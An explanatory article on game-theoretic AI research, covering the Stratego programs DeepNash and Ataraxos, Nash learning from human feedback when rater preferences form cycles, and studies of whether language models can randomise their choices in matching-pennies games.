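In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on their side of a ten-by-ten board. The players then take turns moving one piece. When two pieces meet, the players reveal both, and the weaker one usually leaves the board. Capturing the opponent's flag wins the game.

DeepNash, which Google DeepMind presented in 2022, learned Stratego by self-play, using R-NaD and a neural network. After a fixed number of learning steps, without waiting for play to settle exactly, the program made its current policy the new reference and shifted gradually from the old penalty to the new one. The network gave every legal move some probability, including obvious blunders, so the researchers also trained it to drop very improbable moves and filtered out remaining mistakes during play.

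Perolat and colleagues report that DeepNash won over 97% of its games against each of eight earlier programs. In April 2022 it won 42 of 50 ranked games against people on the Gravon website and reached third place in its rankings. DeepNash could produce billions of different starting arrangements. It usually protected its flag with bombs but sometimes left it exposed, which made the flag harder to find. In one game it chased a strong piece with a weak one, as if the weak piece were its strongest. The opponent attacked the weak piece with their Spy, the only piece that can defeat the strongest one by attacking it, and lost the Spy.

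### Ataraxos

A different group has since built a much stronger program, Ataraxos, for far less money. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) reports that it beat four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. *Nature* published the work on 30 September 2026, according to ABC Color's *Un modelo de IA se impone a los mejores jugadores* (2026).

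| | DeepNash | Ataraxos |
|---|---|---|
| Training hardware | 1,024 TPU nodes for 2–3 months | 16 H100 chips for a week, plus 4 for four days |
| Estimated cost at 2025 prices | $3–4.5 million | Under $8,000 |
| Self-play games | About 5.5 billion | About 160 million |
| Search during play | No | Yes |
| Demonstration games at a world championship | 19 wins, 9 losses (2023) | 38 wins, 2 losses (2025) |

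The cost of training DeepNash is a rough estimate, since it relies on one researcher's memory of how long the training took. The figure for Ataraxos covers a single training run and excludes the experiments that led to it.

Ataraxos uses a fixed reference when it learns to move its pieces. This reference is the policy that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for it. The penalty starts strong and then declines, and the learning steps shrink with it so that they stay small enough for the penalty to damp the cycles. When Sokota and colleagues reduced the penalty too slowly, the program remained weak. When they reduced it too fast, the program improved quickly but then stopped varying its play, learned little more and often became easy to exploit.

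The other main difference is that Ataraxos searches before each move. A second network, trained on self-play games, predicts the opponent's hidden pieces. Ataraxos samples many possible arrangements from these predictions and tries each candidate move against them, playing on for up to 40 moves with its own policy on both sides. It then uses the results as training data for one more policy update, which applies only to the current decision, and draws its move at random from the updated policy.

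The search took about 1.26 seconds per move and raised the program's Elo rating, a standard measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218. That gap predicts a score of about 67% against the version without search, although Sokota and colleagues warn that Elo is an imperfect measure in Stratego. The search update also includes a penalty for departing from the network's policy. Removing this penalty lowered the rating to 1733, far below the version without search, because the search exploited quirks in the simulated opponent that real opponents didn't share.

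They also applied the method to Barrage Stratego, a faster version with eight pieces per player. Without search, the program beat Niemeijer by 26 games to 21, with 3 draws. With search, it won by 31 to 14, with 5 draws, even though he'd had 50 games to study its style.

### Ordinary policy gradients

Apart from the search, Ataraxos trains with fairly standard tools. A policy-gradient method adjusts a network's weights so that actions that did better than expected become more probable. The most common version, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how much the policy can change in one update. Many researchers thought these methods were unsuitable for games with hidden information because the methods tend to cycle.

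Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, suspected that earlier experiments had simply used poor settings. They started from the update rule of magnetic mirror descent:

$$\pi_{t+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}[q(a)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\rho)-\frac1h\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi,\pi_t).$$

KL measures how much two probability distributions differ. The rule favours actions with high values, penalises distance from the reference ρ and limits distance from the current policy $\pi_t$. PPO has a counterpart to each of these three terms. Its usual bonus for random play works much like a penalty for distance from a reference that plays every action with equal probability, but researchers typically set the bonus too low for these games.

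Rudolph and colleagues compared seven methods over 7,000 training runs in a version of Liar's Dice and four versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden moves. They tried 50 combinations of settings for every method in every game, then retrained with the best five. Three general policy-gradient methods, including PPO and magnetic mirror descent, had roughly equal exploitability. The specialised methods, which included R-NaD and neural versions of fictitious play and CFR, did no better. R-NaD and neural fictitious play sometimes matched those three but usually did worse.

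R-NaD's proof of convergence evidently gave it no advantage here. The proof concerns where learning ends up, but each run in this study lasted only ten million steps. *NashPG* (2025) suggests that the weakness lies in how R-NaD learns between changes of reference. In its experiments, replacing that part with PPO substantially improved results in larger games but could worsen them in the smallest ones.

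Results also depend heavily on settings. *GARIP* (2026) compares methods at their default settings in Kuhn poker, a game with only a few decision points. It reports an exploitability of 0.54 for magnetic mirror descent, 0.30 for R-NaD and 0.076 for its own method, which uses a running average of past policies as the reference. The paper describes the methods as tied when each has its best settings.

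Rudolph and colleagues stress that they tested only five games, four of them fairly similar, and only one representative of each specialised family. *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) adds that such games require little exploration, since a program soon wins by chance. A program by Straka and colleagues offers some evidence that policy gradients also work in longer games. It learned Generals.io only from wins and losses, and after a week of training on four graphics chips it beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

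### Measuring exploitability in a game too large to solve

Those victories don't show how exploitable the program is. Computing exploitability exactly requires finding the best possible opponent. An algorithm does this by holding the policy fixed and working backwards from the end of the game. At each of the opponent's decision points, it weights the possible hidden situations by how often the fixed policy leads to them, then picks the best action. Rudolph and colleagues cut this computation to 30 to 90 seconds in games with up to 27 million decision points, but Perolat and colleagues consider it intractable in Stratego.

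The usual substitute is to train an opponent against the policy, which gives a lower bound on how much the policy can be exploited, as was done with the Liar's Poker program Solly. If the opponent gains nothing, the policy may be sound or the opponent may have trained badly. The measurements can also be noisy. In one game, *GARIP* reports that trained opponents scored −1.72 on average against policies from ordinary self-play and −0.04 against policies from fictitious play, but the spreads were more than 2 over ten runs, so the difference is little evidence that one method produces less exploitable policies.

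Search makes this test take much more computing time. Ataraxos's training games averaged about 1,280 moves. At that length, with 1.26 seconds for each of Ataraxos's own moves, a game takes about 13 minutes on one chip. If an opponent needed a million games to learn, those games would take over 70 times as much computing time as Ataraxos's entire training. Testing the network with search turned off takes far less, but the resulting bound applies only to the network.

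A match against people also gives a lower bound on exploitability, but if the program wins, the bound is zero. In the betting game, a more exploitable policy can get better results against people than the equilibrium policy would. Suppose Bettor bluffs with every low card, and the people playing Caller call only half the time instead of two thirds. Bettor earns half a coin per hand, while the equilibrium policy would earn a third. But an opponent who always calls would reduce Bettor's earnings to zero, whereas the equilibrium policy earns a third of a coin against any Caller.

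Google DeepMind (2022) nevertheless presented DeepNash's ranking on Gravon as a sign of how hard it was to exploit. Sokota and colleagues give several reasons to doubt this. Most of the best players had left the site by then. Those who remained didn't know they were facing a program, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses typical of one. They also didn't know that its policy was fixed, so they couldn't be sure that a trick that worked once would work again. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash lost to most of the highest-ranked players who faced it.

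The match against Niemeijer was a tougher test. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, had three weeks to study it between games and earned extra money for each win or draw. But he had only 20 games in which to try ideas, while a program trained to beat Ataraxos could try millions of them. Google DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so nobody can now train an opponent against it. The code for Ataraxos is public, so other researchers could retrain its network for a few thousand dollars and then train an opponent to beat it.

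## Training language models on preferences that form a cycle

Stratego and poker have rules that determine who wins, but there are none for judging a language model's answers, so developers ask people to compare pairs of answers and train the model on their choices. A group's preferences can form a cycle even if each member's preferences are consistent.

Suppose three equally large groups of raters rank three answers to the same question.

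| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | A | B | C |
| **Group 2** | B | C | A |
| **Group 3** | C | A | B |

Groups 1 and 3 prefer A to B, groups 1 and 2 prefer B to C, and groups 2 and 3 prefer C to A. Each answer therefore beats one rival by two to one and loses to the other by the same margin. No set of scores can represent these majority preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B a higher score than C, and C a higher score than A.

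Any model that always gives the same answer loses to a rival that gives the answer two thirds of raters like better. If the model gives A, B and C with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$, a rival that always answers C wins with probability

$$\tfrac23 p_A+\tfrac13 p_B+\tfrac12 p_C=\tfrac12+\tfrac16\,(p_A-p_B),$$

where a tie counts as half a win. C therefore has an advantage unless $p_A$ is at most $p_B$. By the same reasoning, A has one unless $p_B$ is at most $p_C$, and B has one unless $p_C$ is at most $p_A$. All three conditions hold only if the model gives each answer a third of the time.

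### Fitting a score to each answer

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), uses scores anyway. Developers first fit a reward model, a neural network that gives every answer *y* a score *r*(*y*). They usually assume the Bradley–Terry formula, in which the probability that a rater prefers *y* to *y*′ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}.$$

They then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty of strength β for departing from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula.

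With three equal groups, the best-fitting scores are all the same, so no change to the starting model would raise its average score. If group 1 grows to 34% of raters and the others shrink to 33% each, A's score becomes the highest by a very small margin. Without a penalty, the trained model would then always answer A, although 66% of raters prefer C to A. With β = 0.01 and an even starting mix, it would answer A about 75% of the time and C about 5%. If group 3 were the slightly larger group instead, the model would answer C most often.

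With group 1 at 34%, the equilibrium mix changes only slightly, to 34% A, 32% B and 34% C. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) use a similar example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* to argue that an equilibrium reflects divided opinion better than the highest-scoring answer does.

Fitted scores can also mislead when there is no cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) describe five raters, of whom two rank the answers A-B-C and three rank them C-A-B. A majority prefers C to either alternative, but A has the best average rank and gets the highest fitted score. Liu, Long and colleagues proved that, leaving ties aside, scores that agree with every majority exist exactly when there is no cycle. Such scores therefore exist in this example, and the error comes from the Bradley–Terry formula.

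### Nash learning from human feedback

Munos and colleagues replace the reward model with a preference model, which reads a prompt and two answers and estimates the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers the first. Two copies of the language model then play a game in which each tries to give the answer people prefer. If $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ is the probability that an answer from policy π beats one from policy π′, the goal is

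$$\pi^*=\arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\,P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Subtracting one half from each payoff makes this a zero-sum game. No other policy can beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) shows that the method reproduces a voting rule called a maximal lottery, which picks the winner at random using the equilibrium probabilities.

A cycle does not always require a random policy. Liu, Long and colleagues add a fourth answer that narrowly beats each of the three in a cycle, which makes always giving the fourth answer the only equilibrium. They also prove that, when no two answers tie, the game has a pure equilibrium exactly when one answer beats every other.

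### Circling, and the effect of a penalty

If a model in training mostly answers B, the raters in the first example prefer A, so training moves the model towards A. Once it mostly answers A, they prefer C, and once it mostly answers C, they prefer B again. In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) simulated a cycle of three answers with majorities of 90%, 90% and 80%. When they repeated DPO with fresh comparisons in each round, the model jumped from giving one answer almost every time to giving another. It also cycled under iterative IPO and SPPO, two methods that don't assume scores, because they closely follow multiplicative weights.

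The average of the policies would approach the equilibrium, as in matching pennies, but developers release the latest policy. *Magnetic Preference Optimization* (2024) says that storing and running every past version would take too much memory and computation, and Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues know of nobody who has averaged language models in this way.

Munos and colleagues restore convergence with the same kind of penalty as in Stratego, using the starting model as the reference policy and τ as the penalty's strength. With this penalty, the game has a single equilibrium. Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the model against a blend of its current policy and the starting model. They prove that after *T* rounds the current policy's distance from the equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(*T* + 1)), so halving τ quadruples the rounds needed for a given guarantee.

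The new equilibrium depends on the starting model. Each answer's probability is proportional to its starting probability times $e^{w/\tau}$, where *w* is how often that answer beats one sampled from the equilibrium policy. The table shows the resulting probabilities for the three equal groups.

| Penalty τ | A | B | C | Share who prefer a rival that always answers C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% | 55.0% |
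| 0.1 | 60.3% | 17.4% | 22.3% | 57.2% |
| 0.02 | 38.8% | 26.6% | 34.6% | 52.0% |
| No penalty | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 50.0% |

With the stronger penalty, training makes the model easier to beat than it was at the start. B loses to A, the most common answer, so training moves probability from B to C. This makes the model less likely to give B, the only answer that beats C. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies the penalised solution with the quantal response equilibrium, which economists use to describe players who are more likely to choose better options but don't always choose the best one.

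### Guarantees for the released model

COMAL removes this dependence on the starting model by updating the reference policy repeatedly, as DeepNash did. In the simulated cycle, it was the only method tested that reached the true equilibrium. The proof assumes that some equilibrium gives a positive probability to every answer the starting model could produce. This is implausible for a language model because it can produce countless answers that nearly everyone dislikes.

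Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), in *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, keep the reference fixed. Their method takes a trial step, measures how often each answer beats the trial policy, then returns to its starting point and uses those results to take the real step. Like the optimistic updates in matching pennies, this responds to the policy the opponent is moving towards. The distance from the penalised equilibrium shrinks by at least a constant factor per update. With a suitably small penalty, the current policy comes within ε of the original equilibrium after roughly 1/ε updates. If the comparisons are noisy, the policy converges only to a region whose size depends on the noise. These proofs cover policies stored as tables, not neural networks.

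*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also proves that the current policy converges, at a rate that depends on the structure of the preferences. But convergence helps little if training never generates the answers people would like best. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that the regret of standard iterative methods can grow exponentially as the penalty weakens, because they explore too little. The paper's alternative explores deliberately and avoids this exponential growth.

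*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) leaves the network unchanged. For each prompt, the method samples several answers from the starting model, has a preference model compare them in pairs and calculates an equilibrium mix over the samples. Ten samples require 45 comparisons, so the method uses less computation for training but more for every answer.

### Experiments against standard training

The three main experiments all used language models as judges.

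| | Task | Judge | Result for the Nash method |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Munos and colleagues** | Summarising Reddit posts | PaLM 2 Large | Beat an RLHF model 59.8% of the time |
| **Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues** | General instructions, with Qwen2-1.5B | Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | Beat DPO 70.6% of the time |
| **Zhou and colleagues** | Safety prompts, with Gemma-2-2B | A second Gemma-2-2B trained on preference data | Beat the starting model 77.4% of the time |

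The 59.8% is for the best of six versions of Nash-MD, which differed in how much of the starting model they blended into the opponent. The worst won 28.4% against RLHF, and plain self-play won 48.9%. Munos and colleagues say they did not aim to show that either approach is better, because the two used different learned models and they had not carefully tuned the settings.

COMAL won only 51.3% of comparisons against its closest competitor, a version of INPO with a fixed reference, and chance alone could easily account for that margin on 805 test instructions. Its result against DPO looks stronger, but DPO made one pass over the training prompts, while COMAL made up to seven, with new comparisons along the way. Iterative IPO, which has no guarantee for its current policy, also beat DPO, with a 62.4% win rate. However, COMAL kept improving until the sixth pass, after the other methods had begun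 to get worse.

Zhou and colleagues compared their method with other Nash methods but not with RLHF or DPO. Their method won 50.6% to 53.1% of comparisons with Magnetic Preference Optimization, the strongest competitor.

In both of the smaller-model experiments, the judge also supplied the training comparisons. The results therefore measure how well each method satisfied that particular judge, and people might disagree with its preferences. If a judge compares the same two answers in both orders, the probabilities it gives to the first-listed answer should add up to one. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) shows that some of the method's voting guarantees depend on a condition of this kind, which several current preference models do not have to satisfy.

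### How common the cycles are

Liu, Long and colleagues estimate that about 6% of the possible ways to divide raters among the six rankings of three answers produce a cycle. For more answers, they assume that each rater builds a ranking by repeatedly picking from the remaining answers, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. If the number of raters is fixed, the probability of at least one cycle then approaches one exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the probability that one answer beats all the others falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

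But in this model the cycles come from having few raters. Suppose a favourite answer has a weight of 10 and each of its thousand rivals has a weight of 1. A randomly chosen rater prefers the favourite to any given rival 91% of the time. With only three raters, each rival has a 2.3% chance of being preferred by at least two of them, so about 23 of the thousand will beat the favourite. With a very large population of raters, none would. The model's underlying preferences fit the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, so the theorem is no reason to expect cycles in the population that a preference model is supposed to represent. Cycles that persist with many raters require groups that disagree in a structured way, like the three in the first example. Liu, Long and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Kurrild-Klitgaard as evidence that real preferences can be cyclic.

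*LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) measured how often model judges form cyclic preferences when comparing long answers to questions, and found cycles in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. A judge that chose at random would produce cycles in a quarter of cases, or in half if the count excludes sets of answers in which the first two comparisons already rule out a cycle.

Some of these cycles are clearly errors. A judge that always picks the first answer will prefer A to B, B to C and C to A if each pair is shown in that order. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that GPT-4-Turbo's judgements generally cycled more when the models it compared were closer in quality, as one would expect from noise. GPT-3.5-Turbo's judgements cycled even more, which the paper attributes to bias in a judge that can't tell good answers from worse ones. *ELSPR* (2025)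 treats cycles as faults and removes them from the data used to train judges.

Other cycles may reflect real conflicts between standards. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) constructed cycles from an existing dataset by judging each pair of answers on a different quality, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for another. This construction shows how a cycle can arise, but it doesn't measure how often raters change standards this way. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) explains cycles in a model's own choices as the result of mixing several consistent rankings, much as with the three groups of raters.

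Experimenters can separate the two explanations by collecting more comparisons, with fresh raters and both orders of presentation. Cycles due to noise should then disappear. Zhou and colleagues read too much into their results when they call their judge non-transitive because Magnetic Preference Optimization did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the starting model but beat Nash-MD directly. Both methods beat the starting model, so the majorities form an ordinary ranking with no cycle, even though the results conflict with the Bradley–Terry formula.

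Mistaking noise for a cycle does little harm if the majorities are narrow. Suppose each of three answers beats the next by 51% to 49%. The equilibrium plays each answer a third of the time, but if one estimate falls from 51% to 49%, the cycle disappears and a single answer gets all the probability. This policy is very different, but no rival would beat it by more than 51% to 49%.

### Should a model answer at random?

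*Jackpot!* argues for maximal lotteries because they respect majority rule, which RLHF can violate. Fairness is another argument for them in the example with three groups. If the model always answers A, group 2 gets its last choice every time. Under the equilibrium mix, every group gets its first, second and third choices equally often. Users also continue to see all three answers, whereas a model that always answered A would make A look like the consensus.

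The method doesn't always protect minority preferences. If 51% of raters prefer A and 49% prefer B, the equilibrium is to answer A every time. Even an answer that belongs to a cycle can receive no probability. Liu, Long and colleagues show this with an example of four answers in which the equilibrium uses only three. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* proves that no smooth transformation of the payoffs makes such a game reproduce the spread of preferences exactly, so a developer who wants 49% of answers to be B needs a different objective.

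Random answers can be inconsistent. Someone who asks the same question twice may get contradictory advice, and two people in the same situation may get different advice. Making one random draw per user and keeping to it solves the first problem and gives the population the same mix of answers, but luck still determines what each person gets. This matters more for medical advice than for writing style. On factual questions, one answer will often beat all the others, and the equilibrium is then not random. On contested questions, an answer that sets out all three views might beat each of them, like the fourth answer in the example above. Drawing once per user also requires the model or its software to sample from the probabilities accurately, which language models often fail to do when asked, as the next section describes.

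A deeper objection is that an answer can beat its rivals without being good for users on average. Suppose 51% of users value A at 0.6 and B at 0.5, while the other 49% value A at 0 and B at 1. If everyone votes for the answer they value more, A wins, but its average value is about 0.31 and B's is about 0.75. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this loss as distortion, the best achievable average value divided by the average value that training achieves. In this example, the distortion is about 2.4.

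Comparisons reveal more about how strongly people feel if those who care less also choose less consistently. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the first group would choose A 52% of the time and the second would choose B 73% of the time, so B would win overall. *Distortion of AI Alignment* assumes that people choose this way and that each supplies one comparison, and derives a lower bound on the worst-case distortion of any method. Nash learning asymptotically matches that bound, even if the policy has to stay close to the starting model.

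According to *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026), however, this guarantee covers only the average over all users, and a particular group may do much worse. Developers could train a separate policy for every combination of groups a user might belong to, but ten overlapping groups produce up to 1,024 combinations, with little data for many of them.

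## Language models asked to make random choices

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software around it draws each token at random from probabilities that the model supplies. The same prompt can therefore lead to different answers, but this does not ensure that a model can randomise well in a game. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) tested whether six models could choose the right probabilities and whether they could make choices that follow a given set of probabilities. Without help, none of the models could reliably do either.

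### Asymmetric matching pennies

Foster used a version of matching pennies that Goeree and Holt had tested on people in 2001. Row wants to match Column, and Column wants to avoid a match. Row's prize is listed first in each cell. The base prize is *u* dollars, and *k* multiplies one of Row's prizes.

| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays Top** | *ku*, *u* | *u*, 2*u* |
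| **Row plays Bottom** | *u*, 2*u* | 2*u*, *u* |

Let *p* be the probability that Row plays Top. Column then expects *pu* + 2(1 − *p*)*u* = (2 − *p*)*u* from Left and (1 + *p*)*u* from Right. These are equal when *p* = 1/2, whatever *k* is. Now let *q* be the probability that Column plays Left. Row's two choices are equally good when

$$kqu+(1-q)u = qu+2(1-q)u,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q=\frac1k .$$

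As with the sponsored coins in the first section, raising Row's prize changes only Column's probabilities. Foster set *k* at 2, 4 and 8. Row should play Top half the time in all three games, while Column should play Left 50%, 25% and 12.5% of the time, respectively. A Row player who is simply drawn to the bigger prize will play Top more often as *k* rises.

Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.8 27B and Nemotron 3.5 Lightning have public weights. The other three models, Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are commercial. These are small models, although Foster calls them "frontier" models, and their makers' largest models may behave differently.

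The prompt described a single choice, made at the same time as "another participant". It didn't mention probabilities or tell the model to maximise its earnings, and nobody paid out any money. Each game decision took place in a new conversation, so the models couldn't learn from experience.

Language models often favour particular letters or whichever option comes first. Foster therefore wrote 12 versions of each prompt, combining three pairs of letters as action names, both ways of assigning the letters and both listing orders. Each model with public weights answered every version 40 times, and each commercial model did so 10 times, at base prizes of $10, $100 and $1,000.

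### Working out the mix, then picking one action

When the models reasoned before answering, each of the six, playing Row at *k* = 8, chose Top in 95% to 99.7% of its replies. Similarly, 96% of Goeree and Holt's human subjects chose Top. When the models played Column, their shares of Left choices ranged from zero for Gemini to 47% for Nemotron.

At *k* = 2, every model's share of Top was close to one half, as in equilibrium, but only because half the prompts listed Top first and the models nearly always chose the action listed first. As Row, Gemma did so in all 1,440 of its replies, and the other five models did so in at least 96% of theirs. An opponent who knew the listing order could have predicted almost every choice.

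Foster read a random sample of 68 replies from the games with *k* = 4 and *k* = 8. In all the sampled replies from Gemma and Qwen, and in Haiku's replies as Column, the model worked through the equilibrium and then argued for a single action. In three of its 20 replies, Haiku got its own probabilities wrong or left them unfinished. In one reply, Gemma noted that in equilibrium it would flip a coin, then chose Top "since I have to pick one".

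When Gemma and Haiku played Column, their replies contained two main arguments. Some replies chose Right because it has the larger probability in equilibrium. That is a mistake, since a larger probability doesn't make an action a better choice. Other replies correctly said that both actions would earn Column the same, and chose Left because it could raise the two players' total earnings.

Together these arguments led to Left in about 15% of Gemma's replies and 17% of Haiku's at *k* = 8, close to the equilibrium share of 12.5%. This is a kind of mixing, since it makes no difference to an opponent whether a model flips a coin or happens upon one argument instead of another. But nothing keeps the models at the equilibrium probabilities. At *k* = 4, where the share of Left should be 25%, it was 16% for Gemma and 19% for Haiku.

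Gemini reasoned more about its opponent, but inconsistently. As Row, it usually judged that Column would choose Left often enough to make Top worthwhile. As Column, it predicted that Row would choose Top, so it chose Right. It mentioned Goeree or Holt in 42% of its Row replies at *k* = 4 with a $100 base prize, so its choices may partly reflect what it had learned about the original experiment.

In a single game against a stranger, Top is Row's better choice whenever Column plays Left with a probability above 1/*k*. But if Column can predict that Row always chooses Top, Column plays Right, and at *k* = 8 Row earns *u* instead of the 1.875*u* it would expect in equilibrium.

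### Carrying out a given mix

The second task had no opponent or prizes. Foster told the models to choose one letter with a stated probability and another letter the rest of the time, and tested nine probabilities from 1% to 99%. When the models reasoned before answering and the probabilities were unequal, Gemma, Qwen, Haiku and Gemini chose the likelier letter every time. Luna and Nemotron did so in about 99% of replies.

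A model that always picks the more likely letter, and splits its choices evenly when the probabilities are equal, would miss the nine targets by 15.4 percentage points on average. The six models missed by 15.5 to 18.7 points. Reasoning raised Qwen's average error from 9.1 points to 18.4.

*Failure to Mix* (Yang and Zhang, 2025) found the same behaviour in eight earlier models. When asked to answer "1" 49% of the time, the models answered "0" almost every time. In another test, a genetic sequence matched two genes equally well, and the prompt reported 1,000 earlier matches to gene A and 1,500 to gene B. All five models in this test correctly reasoned that they should choose gene A 40% of the time, but they almost never chose it.

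A model that can see its earlier choices does better on average but is still easy to predict. Foster had each model make ten decisions in a row with a record of its previous ones. With a target of 50%, five of the six models chose the named letter 49% to 55% of the time. But they switched letters from one decision to the next 80% to 99% of the time, so an opponent could usually guess the next letter by betting on a switch.

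Gemma chose each letter exactly five times in all 48 of its sequences, whereas independent draws would produce that split in only about 12. When the target was one third, it chose the named letter exactly three times in 44 of 48 sequences. Once a player has filled a quota like this, an observer knows its remaining choices.

The same thing happened when Yang and Zhang asked for several answers in one reply. When the target for "1" was just under 50%, the first answer was usually "0" and the second usually "1". With ten answers and a target of 15%, most models usually gave exactly one "1", a result that independent draws would produce about 35% of the time.

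In *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models*, Lekeas and Stamatopoulos (2026) observed these habits when four older models played 50 rounds of ordinary matching pennies with a prompt that stated the 50/50 equilibrium. The smallest, Llama-3-8B, drifted towards one side of the coin. The three larger models showed each side about half the time, mostly by alternating.

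When the researchers turned off random sampling, two copies of Llama-3-70B alternated between heads and tails in step, and the same copy won all 50 rounds. The loser could see its payoffs and the full history but never changed its pattern. Both copies played heads exactly half the time, so counting their moves would not have revealed the pattern. Foster cites an earlier version of this paper as evidence that models come to play one action almost every time in matching pennies, but in the revised version only the smallest model does this.

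### Why raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem

Developers can make a model's output more varied by raising its temperature. Before each draw, the software divides the model's scores for the possible tokens by the temperature *T*. If option A's score is ahead of option B's by *g*, then

$$\frac{\Pr(A)}{\Pr(B)}=e^{g/T}.$$

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, measured these gaps in GPT-4o and found gaps of more than 14 for some of the distributions they requested. With a gap of 14, option A is about 1.2 million times as likely as option B at a temperature of 1, and about 1,100 times as likely at a temperature of 2, the highest the service allows. A 70/30 split would require a temperature of about 17.

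Even an unlimited temperature setting would not be enough, because higher temperatures push the choice towards an even split, whatever the target is. An even split is correct for Row, but not for Column when *k* is 4 or 8. When Gemma answered immediately as Column at *k* = 8, raising the temperature from 0.25 to 1.5 moved its share of Left from 28% to 32%, further from the correct 12.5%. If a model favours the wrong option, no temperature will make the right one the more likely choice.

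Temperature also affects every other token in the reply. At a temperature of 2, 13% of Gemma's replies in the game were unusable. Some models benefit from a moderate increase. When Foster raised the temperature from 0.25 to 1 for immediate answers, Qwen's average error on the stated probabilities fell from 17.6 points to 9.1. The error didn't fall further at 1.25.

Temperature is even less useful when the model reasons before answering. Raising it varies the wording of the argument, but the final letter follows from the conclusion, which may be the same every time. Yang and Zhang raised the temperature of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2 and found essentially no change in its choices.

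### A random-number tool

Foster then gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. A model could request up to four numbers per decision and use them in any way. In the task with stated probabilities, all six models used the tool in at least 99% of decisions, usually by comparing the number with the stated probability. Their average errors fell to between 0.9 and 3.0 points, roughly what perfect randomisation would produce with samples of this size.

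In the game, the models had to decide whether to randomise and with what probabilities. The table shows their behaviour at *k* = 8, where equilibrium play is 50% Top and 12.5% Left, except for the last column, which covers all three values of *k*. That column gives Foster's estimate of exploitability as a percentage of the opponent's equilibrium payoff. Arrows run from results without the tool to results with it available.

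| | Decisions using the tool | Top, as Row | Left, as Column | Opponent's gain, all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Haiku** | 99% | 95% → 55% | 17% → 11% | 26% → −2% |
| **Luna** | 85% | 98% → 58% | 23% → 16% | 24% → 4% |
| **Nemotron** | 93% | 97% → 53% | 47% → 31% | 56% → 14% |
| **Qwen** | 56% | 99% → 74% | 2% → 9% | 22% → 4% |
| **Gemini** | 38% | 99% → 78% | 0% → 0% | 16% → 7% |
| **Gemma** | 2% | 100% → 99% | 15% → 9% | 24% → 11% |

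At *k* = 2, every model used the tool in at least 96% of decisions. As *k* rose, Gemma, Gemini and Qwen used it much less. They seem to have used it to break ties, which was no longer necessary once the larger prize gave them a reason to choose one action. Nemotron kept using the tool but played Left far too often as Column. The instructions that introduced the tool may also have encouraged the models to randomise, and Foster's comparison can't separate this effect from that of the random numbers.

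To estimate the opponent's gain, Foster randomly split each model's replies to every prompt in half. Foster used one half to choose the opponent's action and the other to estimate what that action would earn. The opponent therefore learned from only 20 replies per prompt for the models with public weights and 5 for the commercial ones.

With the tool available, the gain was clearly above zero for Qwen, Gemini, Gemma and Nemotron, at about 4% to 14%. It was not statistically distinguishable from zero for Haiku or Luna. But Luna's estimate of 3.7% is almost the same as Qwen's 3.9%, and Qwen's result is clearer mainly because Foster collected four times as many replies from it. The data therefore don't show that Luna is harder to exploit.

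These percentages also don't measure what the model loses, because the game is not zero-sum when *k* is 4 or 8. Suppose Nemotron plays Left 31% of the time as Column at *k* = 8. Row's best response is to always play Top, which earns about 3.1*u* instead of 1.875*u*. But Nemotron then earns about 1.7*u*, more than its equilibrium payoff of 1.5*u*. Gemini almost always plays Right, so Row's best response is Bottom. Row gains little, earning 2*u*, but Gemini's earnings fall to about *u*, even though Gemini has the smaller figure in the table.

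*Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (Yang, 2025) also separated the decision to randomise from the ability to do so. Two players each had seven horses of different speeds and raced them one pair at a time, using each horse once. Picking at random from the remaining horses is an equilibrium. In every round, the software offered each model a randomly chosen horse, which the model could accept or ignore.

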